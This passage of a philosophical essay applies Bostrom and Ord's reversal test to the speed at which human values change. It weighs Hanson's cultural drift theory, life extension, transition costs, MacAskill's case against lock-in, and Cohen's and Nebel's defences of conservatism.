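How suspicious we should be of someone who rejects changes in both directions depends on how likely the best speed was to fall where their judgments put it. Suppose we know only that the best speed is between a tenth of the present speed and ten times the present speed, with equal probability across that range on a logarithmic scale. It is then as likely to be between 0.1 and 0.2 times the present speed as between 5 and 10 times. Because the curve is symmetrical around its peak, a person who rejects some other speed is committed to the best speed being closer to the present speed than to the rejected one.

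| Changes the person rejects | Where the best speed must lie | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze and a doubling | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24% |
| 20% slower and 20% faster | 0.9 to 1.1 | 4% |
| A freeze and fifty times faster | 0.5 to 25.5 | 65% |

Someone who rejects both freezing values and doubling the speed at which they change gives us hardly any reason to suspect bias, because a coincidence with a 24% chance needs little explanation. Rejecting both a 20% increase and a 20% decrease in speed is much more suspicious, because it implies that the best speed is within 10% of the present one.

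The dispute over AI is closest to the last row. Someone could, without contradiction, dread both the fiftyfold acceleration that Hanson forecasts and a freeze, yet think that values should change twenty times faster than they do now. So to show that his opponents are biased towards the present speed, Hanson has to ask them about smaller changes. This is a clear example of the weakness that Bostrom and Ord admit in their footnote on large changes.

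The 24% and 4% fall to 12% and 2% if the best speed could lie anywhere from a hundredth of the present speed to a hundred times it. If the curve has one peak but isn't symmetrical, a person who rejects both a freeze and a doubling is committed only to a best speed between 0 and 2 times the present speed, which is even less surprising. The calculation also assumes that the present speed is unrelated to the best one. If societies tend to adjust the speed of value change to what they can cope with, the best speed is more likely to be close to the present one than the table suggests.

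### The standard of evaluation

People in a society can become taller or live longer and still judge the results by much the same values. But a change in their values also changes how they judge the results. Before we can say whether such a change would be good, we need a standard of evaluation, meaning the set of values we use to judge it.

If we judge values by the ones we hold now, ours will look better than almost any alternative, because people with other values would pursue other things and would usually produce less of what we care about. People often use this to argue against value drift, claiming that if future people stop aiming at what we value, the future will be worse than it could have been. The obvious reply is that the future will be worse by the old values and better by the new ones.

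Bostrom and Ord's reasoning fails here because it assumes that the curve stays where it is while a society moves along it. If people judge their values by those same values, the peak moves with them, so people in any age would find that their own values were a local optimum. When people reject every change to the content of their values, status quo bias need not be the reason, and their rejection doesn't show that the values are good.

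Our present values may not be the best ones, even by their own standard. Many people wish they were more patient or less prejudiced, so by their present values, some change in themselves would be an improvement. By Aristotle's own values, a change in his views on slavery may have been an improvement too.

The speed of value change differs from the content of values because people can hold a set of values without believing that those values are changing at the right speed. If someone wanted only to keep future values as close as possible to their own, the best speed would be zero. In the worked example, b would then be 0 and W(r) would be −cr². They would want a freeze and would pass the reversal test, since they welcome slower change. To reject a freeze, a person has to see some good in change. The best speed then depends on how much good they see in it and how steeply the downsides rise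 with speed, and there is no general reason for that to be the present speed unless they value the present pace for its own sake. So the premise of the reversal test can hold for the speed of value change even though it fails for the content of values.

Even cultural relativists who think that talk of moral progress makes no sense can take the reversal test on speed, as long as they judge faster and slower change by the same culture's standard. The 2021 review *Moral progress* describes relativists who reach that conclusion because they hold that each culture has its own frame of reference for morality and that there is no global one. The review disagrees with them and reports that most philosophers accept that moral progress is possible in principle.

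A commenter on the LessWrong post *For the past in some ways we are moral degenerates* suggests that if values drift at random, values that move away from ours become different but not worse. Someone who accepts this can't object that faster drift leads to worse values. They could still object to the disruption, for instance if rapid change estranged parents from their children, and ask how much disruption other speeds would cause.

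The test works better with a fixed measure, such as health or satisfaction with life. Using the values of later people doesn't help, because they are likely to approve of whatever changes produced them, as Carlsmith pointed out against Hanson. With a fixed measure, the curve stays where it is, and we can apply the test even to the content of values. For example, we can ask whether people would be healthier and more satisfied if they deferred to their elders slightly more, or slightly less. Someone who thinks that either change would make things worse should be able to say why.

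The choice of standard also affects what we can learn from history. In the discussion of *Against immortality*, Cotton-Barratt asks in what year it would first have been good to make people immortal, and worries that if people had been immortal for the last thousand years, the world might have improved less. One danger Cotton-Barratt has in mind is a dictator who never dies, which we can fear whatever our values are. But if immortality had also slowed value change, we would dislike the result partly because the people in that world had values unlike ours. That part of our dislike isn't evidence against slowing value change now.

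### Control over future generations

Bostrom and Ord come closest to value drift when they discuss the control that one generation has over the next, which Sandel would apparently like to reduce. They point out that parents already influence what kinds of people there will be through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancies, embryo screening, the mother's diet and how they raise their children.

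The reversal test also applies to parents' control over their children's values. If parents had complete control and wanted their children to resemble them, values would hardly change. If parents had no influence, values could change a great deal in a single generation. So a person who fears faster drift has some reason to want more parental control, and a person who fears a freeze has some reason to limit it. Many people have both fears, and if they also think parents now have the right amount of influence, they need to explain why. Someone with Sandel's view would accept less influence, and presumably more children whose values surprised their parents.

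But control and speed don't always go together. Reformers have often used schools to make children unlike their parents, so a generation with great power over the next can use it to speed up change. And when parents give up influence, friends, teachers and advertisers gain more, so the children's values aren't left to chance. We therefore can't infer from Sandel's answer about control what he should think about speed.

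### Would longer lives slow moral change?

In *The ethics of human life extension*, Gyngell (2015) argues that radically longer lives could make humanity less able to evolve, culturally as well as biologically. Gyngell thinks this would be undesirable because it might make extinction more likely, harm the institutions and practices that promote well-being, and hinder moral progress.

Julian Koplin and Christopher Gyngell explain how this could happen in The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research*. Longer lives would increase the population unless people had fewer children, and fewer births would slow the turnover of generations. People also tend to seek out and interpret information in ways that confirm their existing beliefs. If people lived very long lives, some of those in power might have formed their moral views more than a century earlier. Since past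 societies endorsed slavery and made homosexuality illegal, Koplin and Gyngell think that our own moral code is probably badly mistaken somewhere, and that slower turnover could delay us in discovering our mistakes. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* quotes Steve Fuller, who also thinks that breaks with past thought have often needed new generations "unburdened with the experience of their elders".

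If slower turnover is harmful, would faster turnover be better? Koplin and Gyngell can consistently answer that the best lifespan is longer than the present one but not enormously longer, since they would personally welcome another twenty or even fifty years of life and raise the objection only against extreme life extension. A person could also want faster moral change but refuse to shorten anyone's life to get it, because lifespan and the speed of value change are different parameters.

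One advocate of anti-aging research suspects status quo bias among people who rely on death for moral progress. Generations have always died and left the world to their successors, so people may assume that values ought to change this way. But this suspicion needs support from the reversal test. The suspicion is stronger against someone who thinks generations now succeed one another at just the right rate than against someone who wants faster turnover.

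Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, deny that renewal depends on death. They argue that better health would keep older minds flexible, and that societies can use elections and term limits to bring in new people. They point to Germany and the Nordic countries, which have remained innovative while their populations aged. That evidence concerns technology and how organisations work, so it is weak evidence about moral views. Han and de Magalhães also think it is a moral mistake to treat death as a tool for progress, because societies exist for the sake of their members. They conclude that anyone who defends aging now bears the burden of proof, whereas the reversal test places it only on people who would reject both longer and shorter lives.

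The same disagreement came up in the debate about AI when the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that fear of AI stems from a refusal to die and leave the future to one's descendants. Andy McKenzie replied in *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* (2024) that people change their minds within their own lifetimes, as many did about gay marriage and civil rights, and that medicine may be able to treat the decline in the brain's ability to adapt. One commenter added that people who expect to live longer have more reason to explore new ideas, because they will have more time to use what they learn. Another noted that companies also become more conservative with age, so the causes may not all be biological.

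History gives McKenzie's side some support. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* points out that social structures have changed repeatedly as lives have lengthened. A hundred and fifty years ago the average marriage lasted no more than a few decades, and since then people have begun to marry later and divorce more often. Longer lives, then, haven't stopped norms from changing. But as Kass told Sandel, a large part of the rise in life expectancy came from fewer deaths in infancy, which doesn't keep old people in power, so the past century is a weak guide to a world in which most people are healthy at 150.

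### A double reversal test for speed

We can suppose that longer lives would slow moral change, whether or not they really would, and ask what to do about it. Bostrom and Ord apply their double reversal test to lifespan itself. If something in the environment threatened to shorten healthy lives, it would presumably be good to slow aging to compensate. They then ask whether, if the threat receded, people should take up heavy smoking to keep their lives from becoming longer than before. Here is a similar story, invented for this report, about the speed of value change.

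1. New treatments let most people live to 150. Older people keep their positions for longer, and values change a fifth more slowly, so r falls from 1 to 0.8.
2. Someone proposes term limits for powerful positions. These would speed up value change by a quarter and bring r back to 1. The society adopts them.
3. Decades later, another treatment makes old people as open to new ideas as the young. Longer lives no longer slow value change, and with the term limits still in force r will rise to 1.25.
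4. Someone proposes to abolish the term limits in order to bring r back to 1.

A person who would adopt the term limits in the second step and keep them in the fourth has accepted a pace of change a quarter faster than today's. That gives them some reason to want term limits now, before anyone lives to 150. A person who would adopt the limits and later abolish them consistently prefers the present pace, but the ordinary reversal test still applies to them. A person who wouldn't adopt them at all may be content with slower change, or may prefer whatever happens when nobody interferes.

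The story can also be told in reverse. Imagine that a new medium speeds up value change by a quarter, and that a society restores the old pace by requiring long waiting periods before anyone can alter its basic laws. People later lose interest in the medium. If the waiting periods stay, values will now change a fifth more slowly than they do today. Someone who would keep the term limits in one story and the waiting periods in the other, purely because of their effects on the speed of change, prefers both a faster and a slower pace to the present one. Those preferences are inconsistent if the curve has a single peak. The person may be attached to whatever rules are in force.

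These stories are less persuasive than the one about the water supply, because repealing term limits is an ordinary political act, while pouring poison into a reservoir would be absurd. Term limits also affect corruption and how much experience leaders have, so people might want to keep them for reasons unrelated to moral change. By the fourth step, values have been changing for decades, so the people who decide whether to abolish the limits won't use quite the same standard as those who adopted them. One person could judge both decisions now, by today's values, but they would have to guess what life in such a world would be like.

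In another footnote, Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of such poisonings and therapies that leaves average intelligence much higher than it is today. They ask whether people should have refused the therapy or kept the toxin at any point in the series, and they evidently expect the answer to be no.

If the speed of value change were raised repeatedly, most people would want to stop at some point. Raising it by a quarter each round would almost double it after three rounds and make it more than nine times as fast after ten. The point at which a person would stop gives a rough idea of the speed they think best. Some people would refuse even one round in either direction. On the curve in the worked example, this commits them to a best speed between 0.9 and 1.125 times the current one, which had only about a 5% chance of being right before they gave any reason for it.

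## Reasons to prefer a middle speed

Someone who opposes both slightly faster and slightly slower value change needs a reason to think the present speed is about right. Bostrom and Ord considered four kinds of reason for leaving a parameter alone: evolution has already set it well, the burden of changing it would be too great, changing it would be too risky, or the change would do nothing for people who will exist in any case. They thought all four failed as defences of the present level of human intelligence. Some of them work better as defences of a moderate speed of value change, but a moderate speed could be well above or below the present one.

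### Has evolution set the speed?

Bostrom and Ord accept the evolutionary argument only under strict conditions. The parameter must matter today in the same way as it did for our Pleistocene ancestors, with the same trade-offs. Evolution must have had time to bring it to its best value. And whatever helped those ancestors reproduce must also be what makes people's lives go well now. The ratio of heart size to body size may meet these conditions. A taste for sugar doesn't, because it helped people when calories were scarce but harms them now that calories are plentiful.

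Culture evolves too, and much faster than genes, so one might hope that cultural evolution has kept the speed of value change near its best level. The societies that survived would have been those that changed at a reasonable pace, because a society that never revised its customs would have failed when its climate or neighbours changed, and one that revised them constantly would have lost knowledge that took centuries to build up.

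Research on social learning supports part of this story. *The experimental evolution of human culture* reports on 4,800 people in simulations of evolution with a changing environment, where researchers varied what each person could learn from others. Participants adapted somewhat by copying critically, taking up traits that were becoming more common, and sometimes doing the opposite of what others did. Their fitness still fell significantly when the environment changed, and the strong conformity of many participants made the fall larger. The researchers conclude that human social learning is a compromise between staying flexible and faithfully passing on what earlier people knew. *Paradox of diversity* similarly argues that innovation depends on how connected a society is, how faithfully its members copy one another and how varied their traits are, and that increasing any of the three can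 help or do harm. These results make it plausible that the best speed lies between the extremes, but they don't show where.

Hanson doubts that cultural evolution still works well enough to keep values on course. In *Beware Cultural Drift*, a 2024 essay for Quillette, he writes that until a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each nearly self-sufficient and slow to change. Famines, epidemics and invasions were frequent, and a culture that made a bad change could easily die out. A culture's survival was therefore evidence that its customs worked. Then states merged these small cultures into national ones, and a global elite culture formed on top of them. Today's few large cultures are so rich and peaceful that they can survive many mistakes.

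*Our Big Oops*, a post from February 2025, reduces the theory to four quantities. Culture stays adaptive if variety among cultures and selection between them are high enough relative to how fast the environment changes and how fast cultures drift on their own. Hanson compares this to driving, where staying on the road depends on the car's speed, the bends, and how quickly the driver sees and steers. Three hundred years ago the human population doubled about every thousand years, and now the world economy doubles in less than twenty. Variety and selection have fallen, while people have come to admire activists who change culture on purpose.

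Hanson uses "drift" more narrowly than most people who discuss value drift. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he defined it as change that comes neither from selection nor from an evolved program like the one that makes animals respond to the seasons. He didn't claim to know that any one such change is bad, but guessed that a thousand of them together are.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not Hanson's, illustrates the theory. Suppose that each year drift adds d harmful customs and selection removes a fraction s of the existing ones. The number of harmful customs then settles at d/s. With one new harmful custom a year and a tenth of them removed, a society ends up with 10. With five a year and only a hundredth removed, it ends up with 500, but a society that started with 10 would still have only about 320 after a century. When selection is weak, harm therefore builds up slowly,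 and people may not notice it until long after the change that caused it. Halving d reduces the eventual number of harmful customs as much as doubling s does.

Hanson's main evidence comes from companies. Half of new firms are gone within five years, and a firm stays on the Fortune 500 list for fifteen years on average. He thinks a typical firm's culture improves at first and then decays, and that industries progress mainly because better firms replace worse ones. If the world had only a few firms and each lasted for centuries, he would expect much worse corporate cultures. He thinks nations are now in that position. He cites birth rates, which have fallen below replacement almost everywhere in a time of plenty, as proof that culture has gone wrong.

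This gives Hanson a reason to want slower drift or stronger selection, even though he had spent years urging others to accept that their descendants will have strange values. He also passes the reversal test, since he thinks values now change too fast for the selection they undergo and would welcome less change. But he doesn't conclude that anyone should slow AI down. In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), he expects that competition among AIs could make culture adaptive again sooner. *Our Big Oops* adds the condition that the AIs must be free to evolve their own cultures.

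His other remedies are unattractive or hard to carry out. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists eight ways to repair the four quantities, starting with a return to poverty. In *The End of Culture* he suggests using markets to estimate the future success of small groups. Each group's governors would earn rewards when its estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell. He admits that most people don't care much about their group's adaptive success.

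There are good reasons to doubt the theory. The philosopher Tim Lewens argues in *Cultural Selection* that we don't need selection to explain how cultural practices become well adapted. People can also improve a practice by thinking about it and trying variations. If they do this well enough, weak selection need not lead to decay. Hanson considers a version of this reply in Quillette, and says that a learning society would change its mind in unpredictable ways, whereas many cultural changes are predictable. Earlier in the article, he argues against the idea that people are adjusting fixed values to new circumstances, because many cultural changes are hard to predict. Both observations may be true of different changes, but then learning could explain the unpredictable changes, and adjustment to new circumstances could explain the predictable ones.

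Hanson's own poll also gives the rival explanations some support. For *Why Modernist Value Changes?* he asked people which of sixteen causes had done most to change values in the modern era. Loss of religious belief scored 100, confidence in rational analysis 85, and the view that old norms no longer helped societies succeed 82. He thinks much of the world copied the societies that seemed to be winning, and such copying is a kind of selection even if no culture dies. He would have preferred to ask historians, so the poll is weak evidence.

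Adaptive values may also be bad. Bostrom and Ord point out that cruelty and cheating may once have helped people reproduce. Hanson's list of trends that lower birth rates includes gender equality, which most people in rich countries would not give up to have more descendants. He replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, and that anyone who wants their lineage to achieve something must want it to survive. This is a good reason to want values to be adaptive enough for survival, but a society whose values meet that standard can pursue other things.

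None of this supports the present speed. If selection ever tuned the speed of value change, it did so among foragers and farmers whose circumstances changed very slowly. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that the present rate is close to unprecedented, so the good outcomes of earlier change offer little reassurance.

### The costs of adjusting

Bostrom and Ord illustrate transition costs with the metric system. Few people doubt that it is better than American units, but it might still be a mistake for the United States to switch, because the disruption could outweigh the benefits. They don't think the argument from transition costs works against raising intelligence. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula, but only once, and the benefits would be permanent.

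This reply is weaker when the parameter is a speed. A society whose values change twice as fast has to adjust twice as often, for as long as the faster pace lasts. Each time, courts reinterpret laws, schools retrain teachers, and families renegotiate who owes what to whom. But if a society avoids these adjustments by keeping its norms, those norms fit its circumstances less and less well.

We can work out the best compromise in a simple case. Suppose that a society revises some norm every T years, that each revision costs K in disruption, and that after each revision the yearly harm from the norm's poor fit starts at zero and grows by a each year. The average yearly cost is

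K/T + aT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2K/a). If K is 20 and a is 0.1, the best interval is 20 years and the average cost is 2. An interval of 10 or 40 years raises the cost to 2.5. If the society never revises the norm, the cost grows without limit.

Transition costs can therefore justify a middle speed, but the best speed depends on how fast circumstances change. If they changed four times as fast, a would be 0.4 and the best interval would be 10 years. Anyone who defends today's pace on these grounds has to expect a different pace to be best in a calmer or more turbulent century. The calculation also assumes that each revision makes the norm fit circumstances again. Changes that come from fashion or accident cause disruption without that benefit, so a society would do better with fewer of them.

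Institutions find change difficult. Hanson reports in Quillette that managers need five years or more to change a firm's culture, and that two in three attempts fail. Jim Rutt, a former executive, told him that changing a company's culture had largely meant replacing its staff. In one company that Rutt turned around, only about 10 of the original 110 employees were left after a year. A country can't replace its citizens like that, so it has to wait for people to change their minds or for new generations to grow up. This is a reason to doubt that societies could cope with value change many times faster than today's, but a much weaker reason to reject a pace 5% faster.

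Changing the speed itself brings another kind of transition cost. Schools, pensions and constitutions rest on assumptions about how different the world will be in thirty or fifty years. If values began to change faster, people would have to revise those assumptions. Bostrom and Ord's reply does apply here, because a society would have to make this adjustment only once. Slowing down would also take less adjustment than speeding up, since an institution that can cope with a big shift in values every twenty years should have little trouble if the shifts come every twenty-two.

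### Waiting to learn more

Someone who doubts that the present speed is best might still want to keep it because a change could turn out badly. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen music, humour or literature. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains.

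Some losses are permanent, however, and delay can be valuable when people use the time to learn. In an online discussion about slowing AI, one participant argued that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible, so people should take extra time to study it first. In the participant's view, if that time made a wonderful future rather than a mediocre one 2% more likely, the gain would far outweigh a ten-year delay. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that every action is irreversible in a sense, although large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones. To him, the argument therefore seemed to be that people should generally delay large changes to keep their options open, and he asked whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution for that reason. Applied throughout history, such a rule would have delayed much social, material and moral progress.

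The other participant doubted that people in the eighteenth century could have used the extra time, but thought that if they could have, a delay might have been right. Industrialization went well overall, but people at the time did not know it would, so caution could still have been the correct attitude.

Barnett's question is a strong objection to a general rule in favour of delay, but a weaker objection to delay in particular cases, because the value of a delay depends on what people can learn during it. A delay is worthwhile only if pL is greater than C, where p is the chance that people learn something that changes their decision, L is how much better the new decision is, and C is how much is lost by waiting. In 1760 nobody had a theory of industrial growth to test, so p was tiny, while each decade of delay would have meant another decade of poverty and early deaths. AI researchers can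 already run experiments on the systems they worry about, which makes p larger but doesn't settle whether pL exceeds C.

Delaying changes in values also differs from slowing them down. If every change arrived ten years late, changes would still come at the same intervals, so after the first ten years the speed would be the same as before. Caution lowers the speed only when a society can't examine changes as fast as they arrive. Hanson's principle in *Fear Change*, that people should "sufficiently vet each change", therefore limits the speed to the rate at which a society can examine changes. If ten changes are proposed in a decade and a society can examine only four, it must either hold back the other six or let them through unexamined. Its speed limit is then four a decade, which would rise if it got better at examining changes. The present speed may not be at the limit, and Hanson thinks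 it is far above it.

Slower change also has risks, because a society that takes longer to change its values takes longer to give up the ones that have become dangerous. For example, attitudes to military glory that did limited damage when armies fought with muskets could do far more now that some countries have nuclear weapons.

### People who live through the change

Bostrom and Ord explain that there is no general moral reason to bring better-off people into existence if the only benefits that count are those to people who will exist in any case. This restriction matters even more for the speed of value change than for intelligence. A different pace would lead people to meet different partners and have children at different times, so nearly everyone alive in two hundred years will owe their existence to the pace society followed. The restriction therefore excludes most of what those people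 gain from earlier moral progress, but it includes the effects on people alive now, who have to live with one another while values change.

In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", Robin Hanson noted that parents have always tried to pass on their values, "with modest success". In *AI is Acceleration*, he adds that a much wider range of conflicting values now coexist because people live longer and cultures change faster. He expects AI to continue this trend and humans to lose the conflicts, but he also observes that ancestors have usually made great sacrifices to help their descendants prosper.

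If conflict between living people is the problem, change per lifetime is a better measure than change per year. At the same yearly speed, the oldest and youngest adults would differ twice as much in their values if adults ranged in age from 20 to 140 instead of 20 to 80. Anyone who thinks today's yearly speed is right for today's lifespans should therefore want slower change if lives get much longer.

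But some people alive now gain from faster change. A gay couple who can't legally marry may have only a few decades in which a change in the law would help them. A slower pace spares their older neighbours some discomfort but leaves the couple unable to marry. Which pace is better for existing people depends on how many are in each position and how much each has at stake. A large change in a person's own values isn't always bad for them either. Bostrom and Ord remark that children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks they would be better off if they didn't. So concern for existing people is a reason to avoid change that leaves the living unable to share a society, but not a general reason to keep the current pace.

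### Years or events

Hanson's objection to measuring the speed of value change in years goes back at least to 2018, when he suggested that people's concern for later generations should decline with the amount of actual change rather than with time on "arbitrary external clocks". If much more happens in a year, we should expect values to change more in that year.

Hanson's account of economic history shows why the objection matters. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book of that name, he estimates that the economy doubled every quarter of a million years under foragers and every thousand years under farmers, and that it now doubles every fifteen. If the pattern continues, the economy of the next era will double about every month for a year or two, until something else happens. In that time it would grow as much as it would in 180 to 360 years at the present pace. If cultures keep pace with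 the economy, as *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes, values might change about 180 times faster per month but no faster per doubling. Someone who complained about the acceleration would then be objecting only to the rate of change in calendar time.

This would be a good answer if everyone sped up together, because a community of minds running a hundred times faster would experience as much time as we do to argue over each change and get used to it. But human brains would work at the same rate, children would still take about eighteen years to grow up, and a legislature that needs two years to consider a law would still need two years. At present the economy completes about an eighth of a doubling in two years. With monthly doublings it would complete 24, so legislators would see centuries' worth of change in one ordinary term of office.

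For these people clock time isn't arbitrary, because it measures how much thinking they can do. They care about how much values change for each hour of their own deliberation. Hanson could reply, as he told Mowshowitz, that the dominant actors in such an economy would adapt. He could also reply that people could hand their deliberation to fast AI advisers, but that depends on whether people could check the advice, and checking also takes human time. If humans could be sped up too, perhaps as the computer copies of brains that Hanson writes about, the objection to change per year would be much weaker.

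Hanson's own theory of cultural drift also depends on a process that doesn't speed up. *Our Big Oops* says that differences in birth rates are the main selection pressure still acting on cultures, and that they take centuries to work. Drift is a problem because it happens faster than this selection. If selection sped up along with everything else, faster change would do no harm. So Hanson has to compare the speed of drift with the speed of selection, just as his opponents compare the speed of value change with the speed of human thought.

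These comparisons set an upper limit on the speed of change, which depends on how fast the slowest party with a legitimate say can think. Today's speed may be below that limit or, as Mowshowitz suspects, already close to it.

### Why not stop altogether?

Even if fast change is dangerous, the main argument against a complete freeze is that it would make present errors permanent. A reader of Hanson's post *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if our culture had been frozen in 1500. People of that time, the reader says, would have been horrified to learn that women would vote and own land. The reader thinks we are just the latest step in a long chain and sees no reason why we should be different. We judge 1500 by our own values, so our relief that it wasn't frozen proves little by itself. But the argument requires only the premise that we too have made moral mistakes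 that we would want to correct if we saw them.

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays published by the research organisation Forethought, that people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best achievable futures would look like. MacAskill concludes that committing to one vision of them today would be a great mistake, and prefers to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a very good outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Freezing values would defeat the purpose of this reflection, because people could not act on their conclusions.

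A freeze could mean giving up a lot, judging by MacAskill's illustrative figures. He assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that the future, if we do avoid it, will be 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Suppose a freeze removed every risk of catastrophe but fixed the future's value at that 10%. By MacAskill's arithmetic, leaving the risk unchanged and raising the value of the surviving future to 12.5% would be just as good, since 80% of 12.5% is 10%. A freeze would have to be extraordinarily good at preventing catastrophe to be worth giving up the chance of so small an improvement. The figures are guesses, though, and someone who expected free value change to make the future worse could use the same arithmetic to argue for a freeze.

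A freeze would also need someone to enforce it. Parents who want to shield their children from cultural change can teach them at home and choose their friends, but the children grow up and leave, and the parents eventually die. Hanson writes in *AI is Acceleration* that ancestors would need "unprecedented powers" over their descendants to stop them from changing their values. His Quillette essay describes two fixes that would require such control. Conservatives could restore an earlier culture and hold it there, or leaders could take tight control of culture to stop harmful changes. Hanson points out that these leaders would have to do much better than chief executives do with their companies or autocrats with their countries. If they failed, they could use the same power to stop anyone from correcting the failure.

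MacAskill thinks that such control may soon become feasible. The series argues that lasting path-dependence, in which early choices shape the future indefinitely, is likely soon because some people or institutions will gain greater control over the future and face less disruption that could dislodge them. Its proposals for keeping options open include preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, slowing the rapid growth in AI capabilities that might follow, and making commitments explicitly temporary. A temporary commitment provides some of the stability of a freeze but lets people revisit the decision when it expires.

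Rapid drift could also end in lock-in, because values that pass quickly through many possibilities may sooner reach a set whose holders want to prevent all further change and can do so. Someone who fears lock-in therefore has a reason to be wary of very fast, unexamined change too.

These arguments are strong against stopping value drift but much weaker against slowing it. If values changed 20% more slowly, a moral error would last a quarter longer. That could be terrible for its victims, but the error would still end. Modest slowing doesn't need a world government or control over everyone's children, and ordinary measures such as longer waiting periods for constitutional amendments might be enough. So the claim that a freeze would be a disaster doesn't by itself justify rejecting every slowdown.

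### What could favour the present speed

We can test whether a reason favours the present speed by imagining that values had always changed half or twice as fast, and asking which speed the reason would then support. The arguments against a freeze would be the same in either world, and so would the upper limit set by human deliberation, as long as human minds were the same. These reasons explain why a range of speeds is acceptable, but someone who relies on them needs a further reason to think that no other speed in the range is better than the actual one.

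The difficulty of adjusting to a new speed of value drift is a legitimate reason to keep the present one, even for someone who doesn't think the present speed is ideal. In a slower world, people would have built their schools and pensions around slower change, and they would have the same reason to keep that speed instead. But this is a reason against sudden changes. If the speed rose by 1% a year, it would be about 22% higher after twenty years, and most institutions would have had several chances to adjust. Someone concerned only about the difficulty of adjusting should have little objection to a shift that gradual, in whichever direction is better.

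Uncertainty can also favour the present speed. Suppose a person thinks the best speed is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 times the present one, and that the loss from missing it is the square of the distance. Staying at the present speed then has an expected loss of 0.04, and moving 10% in either direction raises it to 0.05. This person can reasonably reject both moves while being certain that the present speed isn't the best one. Bostrom and Ord's argument from risk allows for such a case. But the person would still have to explain why their uncertainty is centred exactly on the present speed, because the result depends on it. If the two candidates were 0.6 and 1.2, the expected loss would be smallest at 0.9, and the person should want to slow down a little.

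## When preferring what exists is not a bias

Bostrom and Ord assume that nobody has a reason to prefer something merely because it exists. Several philosophers disagree, and others doubt that people who can't explain a preference for the status quo are probably biased.

### Is the preference irrational?

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected to losing the old drink, and the company later brought it back. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) opens with this story, and its author, the philosopher Jacob Nebel, asks whether such a preference must be irrational. Nebel uses "bias" for any tendency to prefer an option because it already exists, and he argues that this bias is sometimes rational. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational, so in their terms Nebel's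 thesis is that some people who prefer an option because it exists do not have status quo bias.

Nebel first considers subjective theories of rational preference, which are important in economics. On these theories, nothing is worth preferring in itself, and all of a person's reasons come from what they already want. Subjectivists can still criticize a preference for being uninformed or arbitrary, but Nebel argues that neither criticism succeeds against a preference for what exists.

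Better information would not always remove the preference for what exists, because experimenters have found it even where people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about the existing option. Subjectivists could add that an ideally rational person would ignore which option already exists, but that assumes the preference is irrational without explaining why.

Nebel examines the charge of arbitrariness using a character from Derek Parfit who wants to avoid pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. Subjectivists might call this arbitrary because "on a Tuesday" is an unnatural place to draw a line. But "existing now" is no more unnatural than "mine", and preferring something because it is better for me seems rational. Nebel concludes that a preference for the status quo seems arbitrary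 only because nothing about the existing option makes it worth preferring. Subjectivists can't give that explanation, because they deny that anything is worth preferring in itself.

Bostrom and Ord can accept most of this. They designed the reversal test for judgments about which outcome is better, and Nebel had to extend it to cover preferences. Someone who simply wants values to keep changing at today's pace has made no such judgment, so they have made no mistake, but they also haven't given anyone else a reason to want that pace.

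### Cohen's reason to keep what exists

On an objective theory, some things are worth preferring regardless of what anyone wants. Nebel's example comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and could destroy it to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*. If we cared only about the amount of beauty in the world, we would make the exchange, but that would treat the statue as a mere container for beauty. Money is a mere container for value, so nobody has reason to mourn a ten-dollar bill if they get another. Children are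 not interchangeable in this way. In the Bible, God gives Job ten children after Satan has destroyed his family, and Nebel thinks Job still had reason to regret the exchange.

Cohen also thinks a person's own relationship to a thing is a reason to keep it, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress. A large enough gain can outweigh either reason to keep something, although the loss is still regrettable, and Cohen holds that justice always takes precedence.

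Nebel applies this view to the reversal test roughly as follows.

1. A person opposes both raising and lowering some parameter, such as human intelligence.
2. Either change would damage or destroy something valuable that exists now, such as a way of life.
3. People have a reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with equally good ones.
4. So the person has a reason to prefer the present level to both alternatives.

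Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence may outweigh the reason. But it answers Bostrom and Ord's point about coincidence. Suppose each unit of change from the present level in the better direction brings a gain of s, and each unit of change in either direction does k of damage to existing things. If k is greater than s, the present level is a local optimum only because the society is already there, so the match between the two is not a coincidence.

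Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to his view, because the test concerns the value of consequences and he was describing how people should treat valuable things. Nebel replies that acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. He imagines someone who could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from their own mother, who would then drown. Two deaths are worse than one, but the world where this person doesn't kill their mother may still be better overall. Similarly, a world may be better in one respect because people in it keep the valuable things they have. If so, the conservative reason to keep those things counts in Bostrom and Ord's test, which asks about overall consequences.

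### From valued things to values

Cohen's principle covers statues, people, colleges and traditions, but value drift changes what people care about. A cathedral can outlast its builders' faith, but a pilgrimage can't continue once nobody believes in it. Many practices exist partly because their participants care about them, so a reason to preserve such a practice is also a reason to preserve the values it depends on.

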